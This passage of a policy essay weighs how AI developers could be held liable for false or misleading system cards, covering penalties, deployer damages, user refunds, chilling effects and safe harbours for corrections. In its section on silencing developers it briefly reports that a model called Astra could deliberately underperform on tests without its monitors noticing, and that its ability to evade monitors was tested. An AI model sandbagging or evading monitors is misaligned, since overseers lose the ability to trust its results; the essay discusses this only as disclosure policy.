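A regulator should have to prove only that the statement was false or misleading, that it was material, and that the developer was at fault to the required degree. It should not have to prove that anyone relied on the statement or lost money, since the point is to punish a false report before it leads to an accident.

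The penalty has to be higher when the chance of being caught is lower. If concealing a bad result would earn a developer $50 million and the chance of being caught is one in five, the developer still gains on average from concealment unless the penalty is at least $250 million. Good evaluators inside the company might raise the chance of detection to four in five, and a penalty of $62.5 million would then be enough. Both figures are far above the $1 million maximum in SB 53.

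A deployer seeking compensation should have to show reliance and loss. Reliance is fairly easy to prove if the developer's answers are part of the contract, or if the deployer can produce the memo in which it compared models. Loss is harder to prove. Suppose a developer reports that its monitor catches 90% of unauthorised payments, but it really catches 60%. Out of 100 such payments, it misses 40 instead of 10. If a 90% monitor would catch everything the weaker one does and more, it would have stopped 30 of those 40. A deployer that suffers one of the 40 can therefore show that a monitor as good as the developer claimed would probably have stopped it.

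If the real rate were 85%, the monitor would miss 15 payments instead of 10. Had the developer's claim been true, the monitor would have caught only five of those 15, so the deployer would probably lose its case even though the claim was false. In general, the deployer could not show that the shortfall probably caused a given loss unless the monitor missed more than twice as many cases as advertised. It could still argue that, had it known the real rate, it would have bought another model or limited the size of the agent's payments.

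Legislators could make the deployer's task easier by letting it recover what it overpaid. If it paid $100,000 for a service that would have sold for $80,000 had the developer disclosed the true figure, it could claim $20,000 without waiting for an accident. Investors suing under Rule 10b-5 cannot do this, because the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005) that paying an inflated price is not in itself a loss.

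Liability for larger claims should be limited. In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), a lender relied on accounts that a careless auditor had certified for another company. New York's highest court refused to make auditors liable for negligence to everyone who might read their work. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The same fear applies to system cards, because thousands of businesses can rely on a single one. A reasonable compromise would let direct customers recover accident losses caused by negligence, up to a cap, and remove the cap for fraud.

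Users could rarely prove reliance or loss. Legislators could instead entitle each user to a fixed sum, but the total could be very large. Refunding three months of a $20 monthly subscription to 10 million people would cost $600 million, even if the only fault were one badly worded heading. It would be better for the regulator to bring the case and return the money to users in proportion to the harm.

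| Claimant | Reliance | Loss | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Not required | Not required | Penalty, correction, refunds for users |
| Deployer | Required | A lower value, or an accident that the truth would probably have prevented | Price difference, plus capped damages for negligence |
| User | Left to the regulator, except in fraud | Left to the regulator, except in fraud | A share of refunds |

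### Whether liability would silence developers

The strongest objection is that developers volunteer much of the best information about AI models, and penalties could discourage them from doing so. OpenAI had no legal duty to report that Astra's monitorability had fallen substantially, or that the model could deliberately underperform on a test without its monitors noticing. If every such sentence could lead to a lawsuit, the company's lawyers might replace it with "monitorability may vary between models", and the next system card would be shorter and vaguer.

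Evidence from securities disclosure gives this objection some support. A 2009 study by Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk found that companies gave investors less information after shareholders sued them over their disclosures. In 1995 Congress made it harder to sue over forecasts, and a 2001 study by Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson found that technology companies then published more of them.

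Liability may affect the disclosure of bad news differently. In 1994 Douglas Skinner found that companies gave investors advance notice of about 25% of large earnings disappointments, but of fewer than 10% of other results. He argued that fear of lawsuits was one reason, since a company that speaks early is harder to accuse of hiding the problem. None of these studies concerned AI, and a profit forecast is not much like a monitorability score. Together, though, they suggest that liability discourages companies from making optional predictions more than it discourages them from admitting problems they already know about.

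Liability can also make documents longer. Section 11 puts prospectuses under some of the strictest rules in securities law, and Anthropic's contained 93 pages of risk factors. By 2020 such lists had grown so long that the SEC began requiring a summary whenever they exceeded 15 pages. Companies protect themselves by warning of every risk they can think of, so a new liability rule for AI could easily make system cards longer and less useful.

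The best reply to the objection is to require a minimum of content in every disclosure. A developer could not leave out its detection rate or its depth figure to avoid a lawsuit if the law required both, and vague answers would not help it if the form required a number. But OpenAI's tests of whether Astra could evade its monitors went well beyond what any short form would cover, and a company worried about lawsuits might stop publishing work of that kind. Applying the scienter standard to voluntary material would reduce this loss, though it probably would not eliminate it.

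### Protecting good-faith estimates and prompt corrections

A safe harbour can protect developers that make honest estimates, but Congress's 1995 law is a poor model for one. It shields many forecasts if the company adds meaningful warnings, and several appeals courts have read it as protecting even forecasts the company knew were false. The SEC's older Rule 175 is a better model because it protects a forecast unless the company lacked a reasonable basis for it or made it in bad faith.

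A similar rule for AI could protect a developer from penalties over a measured result if the developer named its test in advance, stated the number of cases and the uncertainty of the result, kept the records for an evaluator and disclosed any contrary findings. It would protect the developer that reported 70% from 200 cases if a later test gave 64%, but not one that ran five tests and published only the best result.

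Developers also need a reason to admit mistakes. If a correction served mainly as evidence against the company, its lawyers would advise it to leave the error uncorrected. US courts bar people from using a repair made after an accident to prove that the owner had been negligent, because otherwise owners might put off repairs. Courts could treat corrections to a disclosure the same way.

The protection could also spare the developer a penalty if it corrected the error within, say, four business days of discovering it and notified its deployers. US companies usually have the same time to announce that investors should no longer rely on their past accounts. The period should start when the developer finds the error, or when a reasonable check would have found it. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had good reason to disclose its classifier gap even after eleven months. Deployers that had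 already lost money could still claim compensation, and the protection would not cover fraud.

Astra's system card has a useful change log. In it, OpenAI dated its correction of the misconfigured health tests 22 September, 19 days after publication, and recorded what changed and why. But the entry omits the old values and the date OpenAI found the mistake. A safe harbour should require both, because without them outsiders can't tell how much an error mattered or how promptly the company acted.

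The entries for 9 September are mostly clarifications. OpenAI added the limitations of its alignment tests and removed a chart comparing metrics "to reduce confusion". Removing a confusing chart is reasonable, but a deployer that had relied on it would want to find it again, so developers should have to keep every earlier version available. Developers should feel free to add limitations they think of after launch, but they should get no protection for any they knew about on launch day and held back while customers were choosing a model.
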